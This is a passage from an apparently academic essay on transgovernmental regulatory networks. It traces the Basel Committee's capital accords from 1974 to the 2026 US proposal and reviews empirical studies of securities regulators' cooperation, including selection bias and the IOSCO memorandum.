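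No court could set aside the accord itself, so it lacked independent review. That matters less if each country makes a real decision about adopting it. Zaring thought this national stage came too late, but Barr and Miller disagree, and the American record up to 2005 supports them. US agencies planned to require the new approach only for about ten of the largest banking organizations, and they delayed it after a study found it would cut capital much more than they had expected.

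Alston's objection is much weaker for the second accord than for the first. Picciotto's is weaker too, although the members still bargained in private. But the committee is an unusually prominent network, and its consultation drew hundreds of comments because banks had a lot of money at stake. A lesser-known network could publish its drafts and receive no comments.

### Countries outside the network

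Even a network that satisfied every member's public could treat other countries badly. Slaughter calls a network's duty to those countries external accountability, as opposed to the internal accountability officials owe their own citizens. Most of the more than 100 countries that adopted the first Basel accord had no part in writing it, and their citizens could not vote out anyone who had. Barr and Miller point out that these countries needed market access and also faced pressure from the IMF and the World Bank, which increasingly treated the Basel standards as a sign of sound policy.

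The committee consulted outsiders more seriously the second time. Developing countries complained that the new accord was too complex for their banks and supervisors, and that it would encourage mergers with banks from rich countries. The committee set up a liaison group that included supervisors from some of these countries, and the group was instrumental in producing a simplified option for calculating capital. The group had real influence over the text, but the committee's members, who then came from only 13 countries, still made the final decision.

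In *Disaggregated Sovereignty*, Slaughter proposes a principle she calls global deliberative equality to address exclusion. Under it, networks should set clear entry criteria and admit any country that meets them, and each member should have an equal opportunity to influence the agenda and challenge proposals. But the criteria may require a certain level of economic or political development, so a network could exclude a poor country without violating the principle and still write the rules that country's banks have to follow.

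She proposes another principle, legitimate difference, that would protect countries whether or not they belong to a network. Regulators would presume that a foreign rule is acceptable unless it violates their own country's fundamental values. This principle is hard to reconcile with how the Basel standards spread. The Federal Reserve, for example, admits foreign banks only if supervision in their home country reaches Basel levels.

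Toope's objection therefore holds up best. Slaughter largely concedes it, writing that having a voice "does not guarantee that you will be heard." The strongest members' training and advice may push weaker members towards the strong members' rules, even when the weaker members ask for help. Slaughter also points out that treaty organizations are unequal, with permanent seats on the UN Security Council and weighted votes in the IMF. A treaty would not necessarily give poor countries more say.

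Better internal accountability can make external accountability worse. When Schröder defended small firms, he was doing what German voters could reasonably expect, but the resulting change went into a standard meant for banks far beyond Germany. Legislators would face the same pressure to put their own voters first, so a network of legislators would help excluded countries only if it included legislators from those countries. Excluded governments also may not speak for their citizens. Barr and Miller argue that where a local elite blocks reform, international standards can strengthen accountability at home.

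## The Basel Committee from 1974 to 2026

According to Zaring, financial regulators almost never cooperated across borders until 1974. Central bankers did, but only on monetary policy. Then two modest banks failed, one German and one American, and the consequences abroad surprised their supervisors.

On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. The business day was over in Germany but had barely begun in New York. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in marks that day and never received the dollars it owed them in exchange. In October, Franklin National Bank of New York also collapsed after currency losses. By the end of the year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had set up the Basel Committee.

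### Who supervises a foreign branch

The 1975 Concordat divided duties between home and host supervisors according to the legal form of a bank's foreign office. A foreign branch is part of its parent bank, so the home supervisor was mainly responsible for its solvency (whether its assets exceed its debts). The host supervisor monitored its liquidity (whether it has the cash to pay what is due). A foreign subsidiary is a separate company, and the host supervisor was mainly responsible for both its solvency and its liquidity.

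Verdier counts the Concordat among the successes of international financial regulation, as his theory predicts, because every supervisor gains from knowing who is in charge. But the supervisors had to fix it twice. In 1982 Italy's Banco Ambrosiano failed. The Italian authorities protected depositors in Italy but not the creditors of its Luxembourg subsidiary, which Luxembourg had not supervised because it was legally a holding company, not a bank. The Committee responded in 1983 with a rule that home supervisors should examine a banking group as a whole.

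The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) got around that rule because it was registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but run largely from London. No supervisor had both the duty and the means to examine all of it. Regulators closed it in 1991 after discovering huge fraud. A year later the Committee issued minimum standards that let a host country restrict or refuse a bank if its home supervisor was inadequate.

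These failures suggest that coordination was only part of the problem the Concordat had to solve. Supervisors could easily agree on who should examine a subsidiary, but examining it properly costs the responsible supervisor money, while many of the depositors it protects live elsewhere. The 1992 standards dealt with this by giving host countries a penalty they could apply under their own law.

### The bargain behind the 1988 accord

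Agreeing on capital was harder, because a common rule would cost some countries' banks more than others'. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its foreign debt, and several other Latin American governments soon followed. The largest American banks had lent the region more than their entire capital. Congress, which was being asked to approve more money for the International Monetary Fund, passed a law in 1983 telling regulators to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other countries to strengthen theirs. The regulator in Singer's account faces the same two demands, to make banks safer and to avoid putting them at a disadvantage against foreign banks.

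Talks in the Committee moved slowly. In January 1987 the American regulators and the Bank of England announced that they had agreed on a common capital measure. The announcement carried an implicit threat, because a foreign bank that wanted to expand in New York or London needed permission from one of the two. Japanese banks had the most to lose, because they had become the largest in the world with less capital relative to their assets than their American rivals. Rogge, in *Transnational Financial Rulemaking*, cites the political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors for the view that Japan was forced to negotiate with the Americans and the British. Oatley and Nabors called the result "redistributive cooperation", an agreement that moved income from Japanese banks to American ones.

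Japan agreed to the outline later that year, the Committee published a draft in December, and the final accord followed in July 1988. Japan won a concession for its banks, which owned large blocks of shares in other companies, bought long before at low prices. The accord let them count 45% of the unrealized gains as capital. A bank that had paid $10 million for shares now worth $50 million could add $18 million to its capital without raising any money. Other countries added their own preferred items to the list of what could count as capital, and each supervisor could choose which of these to allow.

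Verdier predicts that regulators who cannot trade concessions across subjects will either dilute a standard or give in to the strongest states. The Basel Committee did both in 1988. Its members could trade concessions within their own subject, by letting a country that accepted the 8% minimum count more as capital, but each such concession weakened the standard.

### How the 8% rule works

The accord required an internationally active bank to hold capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. To find that total, the bank multiplies each asset by a weight that stands for its riskiness and adds up the results:

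required capital = 8% × (weight × amount, summed over all assets)

At least half of the capital had to be shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves, known as tier 1. The rest, tier 2, could include long-term debt that ranks behind depositors, or Japanese banks' unrealized gains on shares they held.

| $100 million of | Weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100% | $8 million |
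| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 million |
| Loans to banks in OECD countries | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Debt of OECD governments | 0% | none |

A bank with $8 million of capital could therefore lend $100 million to companies or $200 million to home buyers. The rule set no limit on how many OECD government bonds it could buy. The categories were crude. Turkey belonged to the OECD, so banks needed no capital to hold its government's debt, but they needed the full 8% for a loan to General Electric, then one of the most creditworthy companies in the world.

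Banks care about the return on their capital, and the weights gave them several ways to raise it. One was to move from company loans into mortgages, which required half as much capital. If $100 million lent to solid companies earned $500,000 a year after costs and expected losses, the return on the required $8 million of capital would be 6.25%. The same amount in mortgages might earn only $400,000, but the return on the required $4 million would be 10%.

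The bank also has a reason to lend to riskier companies. The accord required the same $8 million of capital whether borrowers were shaky or solid, so if loans to shaky firms earn $1.2 million after expected losses, the return on that capital is 15%. A rule meant to make banks safer could therefore push some of their lending towards riskier customers.

Banks could also move loans off their books. Under the accord, a promise to lend for a year or less required no capital until the customer drew on it, and banks soon offered credit lines that lasted 364 days. A bank could sell $100 million of company loans to a separate entity it had set up, back the entity's borrowing with a 364-day line, and cut its capital requirement from $8 million to nothing. The bank still bore much of the risk, and when investors stopped lending to such entities in 2007, many banks had to take the assets back.

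### Did banks hold more capital?

Banks became better capitalized, at least by the accord's own measure. A Basel Committee working group led by Patricia Jackson reported in 1999 that the average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets among major banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. In 1993, after the deadline had passed, the Committee announced that the Group of Ten's banks with substantial international business were meeting the minimum.

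It is harder to say how much of the increase the accord caused. In 1991 Congress ordered US regulators to take increasingly severe steps against banks whose capital fell below set levels, so American banks had a domestic reason to raise capital. A bank can also raise its ratio without adding capital, by switching to assets with lower risk weights. The average ratio was already above 8% when the accord was signed, although many banks were below that level.

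Japan is the clearest example of a country that met the standard only on paper. Share prices in Tokyo fell by more than 60% between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992, eliminating much of the capital that the 1988 compromise had recognized. In 1998, during a banking crisis, the government let banks value the shares they held at their purchase price and revalue their land upwards. Both changes raised the banks' reported capital when accurate figures would have hurt them most, and neither required the Committee's consent.

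Verdier calls the 1988 accord a major exception to the poor record of collective efforts to raise prudential standards, but adds that it "stood virtually alone and was substantially weakened over time." Zaring gives more weight to the early years, when banks in the main financial centres complied with the accord by the deadline, even though it was costly and no treaty required it.

Both descriptions fit the record, but for different years. The early compliance was real, though it owed much to the threat behind the agreement that two governments made outside the network in 1987. Verdier's reading fits better as the Latin American crisis recedes. His theory would be hard to defend if compliance had stayed strict through the long boom of the 1990s and 2000s, when the temptation to relax was greatest.

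### The second accord and the banks' own models

The Committee knew that the weights were crude, and by the late 1990s the large banks did too. The Institute of International Finance, which represents the biggest banks, argued that these banks should be allowed to measure their own risks. The Committee had already let banks use internal models for trading losses in 1996, and the second accord, in 2004, extended the idea to ordinary loans. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and the accord's formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement.

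This dealt with the General Electric problem, since banks now needed less capital for a loan to a safe company than for a loan to a risky one. It also gave banks an incentive to make optimistic estimates of risk. If a bank's model implied a risk weight of 15% for its mortgages, the bank needed $1.2 million of capital for every $100 million of them, instead of the $4 million required under the 1988 rules. Even the simpler method for banks without models cut the mortgage weight from 50% to 35%, which lowered the requirement to $2.8 million.

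In the US trial that led regulators to delay the accord, capital requirements for the participating banks would have fallen by 15.5% in total, and by 26% at the median bank. The regulators responded with extra safeguards, which suggests that they had not intended such a large cut. They had accepted a method whose results they could not predict, and the people who understood it best worked for the banks.

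The second accord's timing limits how much of the 2008 financial crisis it can explain, although critics often blame it. European countries began to apply it in 2007 and 2008, and large American commercial banks were still using the 1988 weights to set their capital when the crisis struck. Some US investment banks did use the accord's method, under a separate Securities and Exchange Commission programme. One of them, Lehman Brothers, reported a tier 1 ratio of about 11% shortly before it collapsed in September 2008, which is evidence that the measure had stopped working.

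### The G20 takes over the agenda

The networks were slow to respond to the crisis, as Zaring conceded in his exchange with Verdier. In the later paper, he writes that before 2008 banking, securities and insurance regulators talked little to one another, and politicians hardly oversaw them. In 2009 the G20 leaders took charge and told regulators to raise banks' capital, move derivatives trading to central venues, find ways to close failing banks quickly and look at how bankers' pay encouraged risk. The new Financial Stability Board coordinated the work, and the networks wrote the rules. The Basel Committee, which had 13 member countries, also expanded to include all the G20 members.

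Cho and Kelly (2012), in *Promises and Perils of New Global Governance*, describe the G20 in this period as an executive that coordinated existing networks. They argue that the leaders could not have achieved much without these networks, because officials who had dealt with each other for decades could turn a summit's instructions into detailed standards. They also warn that studying only completed standards misses the ones regulators failed to write.

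Their account helps to separate expertise from motive, which arguments about networks often conflate. By 2009 regulators in the networks had long had the expertise to write a stricter rule, but they lacked a reason to impose it on their own banks until the leaders supplied one. This supports a version of the complementarity thesis that Raustiala did not have in mind, in which a summit of politicians takes the place of the treaty. It also undercuts the idea that regulators do best when politicians leave them alone.

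The third accord, issued in December 2010, kept the total requirement at 8% but raised the part that had to be common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, from 2% to 4.5%. It also added a buffer of 2.5%, and a bank that dips into it must limit its dividends. To avoid those limits, a bank with $100 million of company loans now needs $7 million of common equity, up from the $2 million once required. The largest banks had to hold even more. The accord also introduced a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and so constrains even a bank that holds mostly supposedly safe assets.

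### Reviewing each other's rules

In 2012 the Committee also began to monitor its members, which Verdier had said networks could not do. Teams of officials from other countries compare a member's rules with the Basel text and publish a grade of "compliant", "largely compliant", "materially non-compliant" or "non-compliant". Several countries, including Brazil and Switzerland, corrected their rules during their reviews. A government has reason to avoid a bad grade if it has departed from the standard by oversight or wants its banks to be welcome abroad.

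Publicity corrected small departures by some members but had much less effect on a large one that the European Union, a powerful member, had chosen deliberately. In December 2014 reviewers graded the EU's capital rules materially non-compliant, partly because they exempted many derivatives contracts from a capital charge that the accord imposed. The United States, reviewed at the same time, was graded largely compliant. The EU kept the exemption, including when it rewrote its rules in 2024.

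The reviewers mostly compare texts, so they will not notice if an examiner has been told to be lenient. The Committee partly addressed this by asking banks in different countries to calculate the risk of the same imaginary loans. In 2013 it reported that differences in their models could move a bank's capital ratio from a benchmark of 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

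The Committee responded to that finding in the last part of the third accord, agreed in December 2017. This part restricts the use of models and sets an "output floor", which requires a bank to use a figure for total risk-weighted assets that is at least 72.5% of what the standard method gives, even if its models produce a lower one. It was due to take effect in January 2022, but the Committee delayed it by a year because of the pandemic.

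Publicizing delays has also had mixed results. *Basel Committee names and shames regulatory laggards* describes an earlier progress report that listed Mexico, China and the United States among members that had missed deadlines for key post-crisis rules. The reviews continue, and Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reports that Britain received the second-highest grade on two of the older standards and that reviews of the 2017 rules have begun.

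### The American dispute over the last part

The United States has still not adopted those rules. Its regulators first proposed them in July 2023, in a version stricter than the Basel text. According to Banking Dive, the plan would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by 19%, and a later compromise would have raised them by 9%. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the plan's failure to opposition from Congress, the banking industry and others.

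In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its own start date to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans, while the EU applied most of the rules but put off the part on trading risk. The central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee still expected to adopt everything in full, and the Basel Committee records that they unanimously reaffirmed this in May 2025. They did so again on 9 March 2026, and BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that about 75% of members had adopted the standards or would shortly.

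Ten days later the American agencies published a new plan. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's board approved it for public comment by six votes to one. The plan and changes to the annual stress tests would together lower common equity requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next group and 7.8% for smaller ones. A large bank required to hold $100 billion in common equity would instead have to hold $95.2 billion.

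Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 effort, dissented. While a law professor, he had written, with Geoffrey Miller, the study of the second accord's consultation. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, counted more than 20 material departures from the accord, all of which lowered capital requirements, and feared a "race to the bottom" if other countries followed.

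One departure is that, for trading risk, the plan drops the output floor and makes the standard method a ceiling. Suppose trading is a bank's only business and the standard method requires $10 billion of capital. If the bank's model produces $6 billion, the Basel floor raises the requirement to $7.25 billion, while the American plan leaves it at $6 billion. If the model produces $12 billion, Basel requires the full $12 billion, while the American plan requires $10 billion.

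The size of the overall cut is a poor measure of how far the package departs from the accord, because a government could cut capital substantially while staying within the accord, and even 20 departures could barely change the total. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* says that regulators expected the Basel part of the package to raise the biggest banks' capital slightly. The reduction comes from the other parts. By Barr's figures, a new formula for the surcharge on the very largest banks would alone lower their requirements by 3.8%, or $33 billion. The United States had been calculating that surcharge more strictly than the accord requires, and Basel standards are minimums, so a country can relax its own additional requirements without breaching them.

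The majority denied that it was sacrificing safety to benefit the banks. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that many requirements had restricted lending and pushed business towards less regulated firms without making banks meaningfully safer. Waller (2026) wrote in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Christopher J. Waller* that capital requirements "are not free". The agencies expected capital to stay substantially higher than before the 2008 crisis, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026).

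If Bowman is right, this is not an enforcement problem. The prisoner's dilemma assumes that each regulator would like everyone, itself included, to be strict, and a regulator that thinks the strict rule is a mistake has nothing to gain from keeping it. If Barr is right, the situation closely resembles the dilemma. The other members could see the American departures at once in the published text, and could retaliate by loosening their own rules. In the example, such retaliation keeps the two regulators strict. Barr's race to the bottom is the same retaliation, but the prospect of it did not stop his colleagues.

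Barr also mentioned that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%, a change that foreign reviewers would not find by comparing rule books.

The plan set no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). In June, banking and housing groups asked that the rules not take effect before 2028 (Wolak, 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*). Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*). The Committee's most powerful member was then about to adopt a version of the rules, nine years after the Committee agreed on them.

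In 2013 Verdier wrote that higher standards imposed after a crisis "tend to peter out over time". The American plan partly fits this pattern, but the biggest gains of 2010 survive. He also thought that rules might gradually become more binding and international oversight might increase in the coming years. The reviews did increase oversight, but the rules did not become binding.

### Leaving altogether

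A member that dislikes a network's direction can also leave. In December 2020 the Federal Reserve joined the Network of Central Banks and Supervisors for Greening the Financial System, in which officials study the risks that climate change poses to banks. On 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump's inauguration, it announced that it had left, saying that the network's work had spread into matters outside the Federal Reserve's legal mandate. It needed no vote in Congress and served no notice period. By contrast, when the United States gave notice later that month that it would leave the Paris Agreement, a climate treaty, it had to wait a year for the withdrawal to take effect.

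Leaving the Basel Committee would be just as easy legally but would have far greater drawbacks. American banks operate abroad under supervisors who judge them partly by the Basel standards, and a regulator that left would no longer help write those standards. The Federal Reserve has preferred to stay and adapt the standards for use in the United States.

### What a single case can prove

The 1988 accord shows that a network can get its members to accept a costly rule, but it doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the network. American and British regulators pushed the other members to move faster in 1987, as the G20's leaders did in 2009, and there is no way to know what would have happened without that pressure.

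Comparing periods within the Committee's history is more informative. The Committee worked without a treaty throughout, but its members tightened capital rules in 1988 and 2010 and loosened them in between, so informality alone cannot explain the changes in direction. They tightened the rules after banking crises had alarmed legislatures and national leaders, and loosened them in calmer times, when banks were the main ones following the issue.

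It is unclear whether a treaty would have kept the rules more stable, but the European Union offers the closest test. EU law makes the Basel standards binding on member states, and a court enforces them, so France or Germany cannot quietly opt out of a rule once it is adopted. Their governments know this when they negotiate the text, and the derivatives exemption was added during those negotiations. Binding law seems to have caused the rules to be weakened earlier, without preventing it. The comparison is rough because EU members have many other reasons to keep their promises to one another.

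The Committee is also atypical of regulatory networks. A network of environmental inspectors or insurance supervisors may attract far less lobbying and receive far less help from the G20.

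## What counts and statistical tests show

Counts can show how many regulators' networks exist and what they work on, and statistical tests can compare countries that joined a network with countries that stayed out. Both can help show what networks usually do, which the history of one committee cannot. Counting is difficult because nobody keeps an official register of networks, and comparing countries is difficult because they don't join at random.

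### Counting networks

Manulak and Snidal count over 140 informal intergovernmental organizations, and the OECD has an inventory of 144 regulators' networks. The totals are similar, but they are for different things. Manulak and Snidal's list covers only high-level bodies such as the G20, so a working group of drug inspectors could appear only in the OECD inventory.

Manulak and Snidal's figures show a change in how political leaders cooperate. Since 1990, the number of informal bodies has increased about fivefold, while the number of formal organizations grew by only about 6% and levelled off after 2000. Formal organizations still outnumber informal ones by more than two to one. Governments have mostly kept their formal organizations and used informal bodies for new ventures.

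Manulak and Snidal attribute much of this to cheaper communication. In 1866 the US secretary of state, William Seward, sent a 780-word telegram to France that cost $19,540.50, about three times his annual salary. At such prices it made sense to station diplomats permanently at a few large organizations that each dealt with many subjects. Once communication became cheap, leaders could settle broad policy among themselves and leave the details to specialists in national ministries, who could deal with each other directly. If they are right, regulators' networks should have multiplied along with the leaders' bodies.

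Regulatory networks multiplied at roughly the same time as the web spread. Gill and Setyadi (2020), in *An Introduction to International Regulatory Cooperation in ASEAN and New Zealand*, plot the OECD's networks by founding date and find the fastest growth in the 1990s and 2000s. The dates alone can't show whether the web caused this growth, because those decades also brought the end of the Cold War and a surge in global trade, and the Basel Committee and IOSCO are older than the web. Gill and Setyadi add that the European Union produced many internal networks from the 1970s on, and that the United States and Canada then made their own arrangements to deal with European regulators.

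Abbott, Kauffmann and Lee compiled the inventory for the OECD's *The contribution of trans-governmental networks of regulators to international regulatory co-operation* (2018). They wrote a working definition, looked for networks that met it, and gathered information on each one's membership, governance and activities. The OECD had earlier described such networks as loosely structured ties between specialized officials, built through frequent contact, often with little supervision by foreign ministries. It also warned that a complete list would be hard to draw up.

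Of the 144 networks, 87 are regional and 57 are multilateral. The EU accounts for 40, more than a quarter of the total, and only ten of the regional networks have "Asia", "Asian" or "Asia-Pacific" in their names. The typical network is therefore much less global than the Basel Committee. The European networks operate inside the world's most developed treaty system, which is more consistent with networks supplementing treaties, as Raustiala argues, than with networks replacing them.

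The networks often concentrate on setting common standards, but many also exchange experience, collect data, carry out research and sometimes help to enforce rules or settle disputes. Their structures differ so much that Abbott, Kauffmann and Lee deliberately chose three dissimilar networks for closer study, covering insurance, medical devices and medicines. The medicines network, the International Council for Harmonisation, includes pharmaceutical industry associations among its founding members, so a definition that admits only public officials would exclude it.

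Definitions can also exclude the most famous transgovernmental network, the Basel Committee. Gill and Setyadi list it as a supranational body, next to the private International Accounting Standards Board, in a table based on the OECD's categories. Their example of a transgovernmental network is the Chiang Mai Initiative, through which East Asian governments can lend each other foreign currency in a crisis. Most writers on networks would probably classify both the Basel Committee and the Chiang Mai Initiative differently. The total of 144 is therefore best read as a rough minimum for one reasonable definition.

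The growth figures have another weakness, because an inventory of existing networks leaves out those that have dissolved. Suppose regulators founded 20 networks in the 1970s and 20 in the 1990s, and half of the older group has since dissolved. A list compiled today would contain 10 from the 1970s and 20 from the 1990s, so the rate of founding would seem to have doubled when it had not changed.

More networks do not necessarily mean better cooperation. Maggetti and Gilardi (2011) cite research in which dense policy networks became closed to outsiders and slow to change.

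### How selection bias works

To learn whether networks change anything, researchers have to compare members with non-members, but a simple comparison can be very misleading. Suppose that joining a network has no effect on whether a country reforms its securities laws. Of 100 countries, 40 are already planning a reform, and 80% of these will pass one within five years. Of the other 60, 20% will pass one in the same period.

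Countries planning a reform are more interested in the network, so 30 of these 40 join, compared with 10 of the other 60.

| | Already planning reform | Not planning reform | Countries that reform | Share that reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 members | 30 | 10 | 26 | 65% |
| 60 non-members | 10 | 50 | 18 | 30% |

Countries in the network are more than twice as likely to reform as those outside it, but selection bias makes this gap of 35 percentage points an unreliable measure of the network's effect. The countries that choose to join differ from the rest in a way that also affects whether they reform.

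Researchers usually don't know which countries had been planning a reform. If they did, they could remove the false effect by comparing those countries only with each other. They can instead compare each country with its own past, which accounts for lasting differences such as legal tradition, but not for a planned reform that happens to be ready just as the country joins the network.

The most convincing studies compare countries that joined a network at different times for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose two similar countries apply together, but one joins two years later because the officials reviewing its application are busy. If the country that joined first does better during those two years, the network is a plausible cause.

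### Passing a law and using it

Insider trading laws are a good subject for such tests because many countries passed them but did little to enforce them. In *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), the economists Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had such a law, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under it.

Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, collected data on 116 countries from 1977 to 2006 and tested separately whether networks influence the adoption of a law and its enforcement. Countries whose regulators had direct ties to powerful foreign regulators were more likely to adopt a law. IOSCO members were more likely to enforce a law once they had it.

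The two results suggest that powerful regulators influence whether countries pass a law, while IOSCO helps countries enforce it. A powerful regulator can make a law worth passing, for example because its cooperation is valuable, but prosecutions require trained staff and a routine for obtaining evidence. IOSCO, where regulators share what has worked, is a likely place to acquire both.

Selection bias may explain part of the enforcement result, though. Bach and Newman later found that jurisdictions with independent regulators were more likely to join networks. Those jurisdictions may also be more willing to prosecute well-connected traders, in which case some of the enforcement attributed to IOSCO membership would have happened without it.

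*The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* (2010) offers a rival explanation without networks. It finds that governments were more likely to adopt and enforce these laws when they had to compete for foreign capital, and when electoral rules made it easy for voters to punish them for a weak economy. Domestic institutions mattered less as competition for capital grew, and vice versa.

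Both explanations could be right, since a government that wants foreign investors has reason to pass an insider trading law, build ties with the SEC and join IOSCO. Separating their effects would require comparing countries that face similar competitive pressure but differ in the strength of their ties to other regulators.

*Compliance and Soft Law* (2002), by the legal scholar Daniel Ho, asks why countries implement the first Basel accord. In Simmons's 1994 survey, only about ten countries still lacked a risk-weighted approach like Basel's. This leaves little variation in whether countries adopted the accord, but researchers can still compare how early they adopted it and how fully they applied it. Most adopters did not belong to the Basel Committee, however, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the effect of membership.

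### What followed when securities regulators signed

Regulators can sign IOSCO's 2002 memorandum on sharing evidence only after a review of their legal powers. It had eight signatories in its first year and 129 twenty years later, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. Gradual entry is useful to researchers because two countries are linked only once both have been admitted, so the links began at many different dates. By January 2020 regulators from 116 countries had joined, which makes 116 × 115 / 2 = 6,670 pairs of countries.

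*Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators* (Silvers, 2020) used these dates to test whether the memorandum improved enforcement. After countries joined, cross-border enforcement increased and liquidity became cheaper to provide, which roughly means that investors could trade shares promptly at lower cost. Silvers also reported, in a 2018 summary on the Oxford Law Blogs, that companies' financial reporting improved.

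Enforcement cases might have increased because there was more fraud, or because the SEC became more eager to pursue it abroad. Countries joined on different dates, which helps test the second explanation, since a change in the SEC's priorities would affect cases in many countries at once, including those that had not joined. The different dates are less useful for testing whether fraud increased.

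Regulators had other ways to seek help from abroad before the memorandum. The SEC's *International Enforcement Assistance* lists two that remain in use: requests under mutual legal assistance treaties, and letters from a US court asking a foreign court for evidence. Silvers's result therefore concerns what the non-binding memorandum added to a system that already included treaties.

### Eleven per cent more investment

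If investors feel safer when regulators cooperate, they should put more money into the countries concerned. Silvers (2020), in *Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets?*, tested this with data on cross-border holdings of shares from 2001 to 2017. In simplified form, the model is

expected investment from country i in country j in year t = exp(aᵢⱼ + bᵢₜ + cⱼₜ + β × linkᵢⱼₜ)

The variable link is 1 once both countries have been admitted to the memorandum, and 0 before that. The term a covers anything permanent about the pair, such as a shared language. The term b covers anything that leads investors from country i to invest more abroad in general that year, and c covers anything that makes country j more attractive to all foreign investors that year. With these accounted for, β measures the change that occurs when a link begins.

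An example shows how this deals with selection bias. Suppose country A joins in 2008, when country B is already a member and country C is not. If A joined because it was already cleaning up its stock market, investors from both B and C should find A more attractive, and the term c accounts for that. Suppose C's investors then increase their holdings in A by 17% and B's investors increase theirs by 30%, although both groups are otherwise expanding abroad at the same rate. The effect of the link is 1.30 / 1.17 ≈ 1.11, an increase of about 11%.

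That is also Silvers's estimate, which corresponds to a β of about 0.10. Agreements between just two regulators were associated with a 9% increase, but Silvers gives that figure less weight because regulators may choose their partners with investment in mind.

Silvers finds no effect where governments restricted the movement of capital, which makes sense because a securities regulator cannot lift such restrictions. The effect was larger between regulators in developed markets, between distant countries, and where the country receiving the money had a weak rule of law. Distant investors know less about local firms, so they have more to gain from a regulator that can investigate on their behalf.

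About 78% of the increase came in the year the link began. Investigations usually take longer than that, so investors were probably reacting to the prospect of better enforcement more than to any case they had seen.

Silvers studied cross-listed companies, whose shares trade on a foreign exchange as well as at home. In the year after the regulators in the two countries became linked, these companies' share prices followed world markets more closely and their home market less closely than in the year before. Among companies listed only at home, large ones also became more integrated with world markets when their regulator joined, but small ones did not.

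All this depends on whether the dates of the links were unrelated to investors' plans. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Influence of Cross-Border Cooperation on Equity Market Liquidity* (2018), another summary by Silvers, describes the memorandum as arguably independent of firms and investors, and to some extent of the regulators themselves. Heads of state wanted it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when terrorist financing became an urgent concern. When a country joined then depended on how fast it could change old secrecy laws and how busy the reviewers were. A government that joined to please investors from one country would also have gained links with more than a hundred others, on dates it could not control.

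This is a good argument, but countries that joined early may differ from those that joined late. If more of the early members were rich, and a reforming country appealed especially to investors from rich countries, investment from early members would grow faster for reasons unrelated to the memorandum. In the example, A's reforms might have attracted B's investors more than C's, and the extra investment would appear in the model as an effect of the link. The larger effect between developed markets would fit this explanation as well as it fits Silvers's.

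The dollar estimate needs more caution. Silvers multiplies 11% by average cross-border holdings of $16.8 trillion and gets about $1.8 trillion. But the model compares linked pairs of countries with unlinked ones. If investors sold shares in a country not linked to their own and bought shares in one that was, the gap between linked and unlinked pairs would widen without any increase in total foreign investment.

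According to Silvers, a 2020 study by Mark Lang and colleagues looked at mutual funds from countries that had no part in a given link between regulators. For example, when regulators in Brazil and the United States begin to cooperate, a Norwegian fund that owns Brazilian shares benefits because Brazilian companies also listed in New York come under closer scrutiny. Lang and colleagues found that such funds moved money into companies with a US listing and out of companies in the same country without one, but did not move money between countries.

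That evidence suggests the memorandum made some companies more attractive at the expense of others in the same country. Silvers replies that the fund data covered less than a tenth of cross-border share holdings, and that the test could not rule out other changes in the countries receiving the money. His own design is better suited to testing whether countries gain overall. The two results are also compatible, since a Norwegian fund may move money from some Brazilian companies to others while American investors buy more Brazilian shares.

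The political origin of the memorandum makes the test cleaner but less informative about theories of networks. If heads of state pushed regulators into it, the gains are not evidence that regulators cooperate best when left to themselves. Those gains are closer to what the G20 achieved with the Basel Committee after 2008.

### Private experts, regulators and ministries

Officials are only one kind of international rule-maker, and who writes a standard may affect how it spreads. In *Three Pathways to Global Standards*, Gadinis (2015) compares three influential financial standards: one by private experts at the International Accounting Standards Board, one by the regulators of IOSCO, and one on money laundering by the Financial Action Task Force, which Gadinis treats as a network of ministries.

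He explains the spread of all three partly by network effects. Each country that adopts a standard strengthens the next one's material incentive to adopt it, much as a telephone becomes more useful when more people own one. The eighth regulator to sign IOSCO's memorandum gained seven partners, and the hundredth gained 99. Other theories hold that officials gradually come to share the same beliefs, but network effects don't require officials to persuade each other.

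The three groups have different advantages. Gadinis argues that a separate private network lets practitioners promote their ideas without the political and institutional constraints on government officials. Ministries have the backing of political leaders. For example, the G7 governments created the Task Force because the 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking, adopted the year before, had disappointed them by not setting up an institution to involve banks in preventing money laundering. The UN has never required its members to adopt the Task Force's recommendations, though the Security Council and the General Assembly have referred to them in resolutions.

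With only one network of each kind, the effect of who wrote the standard is hard to separate from the effect of its subject. Simmons had already explained why accounting and money laundering rules spread differently, without considering whether accountants or finance ministries were in charge.

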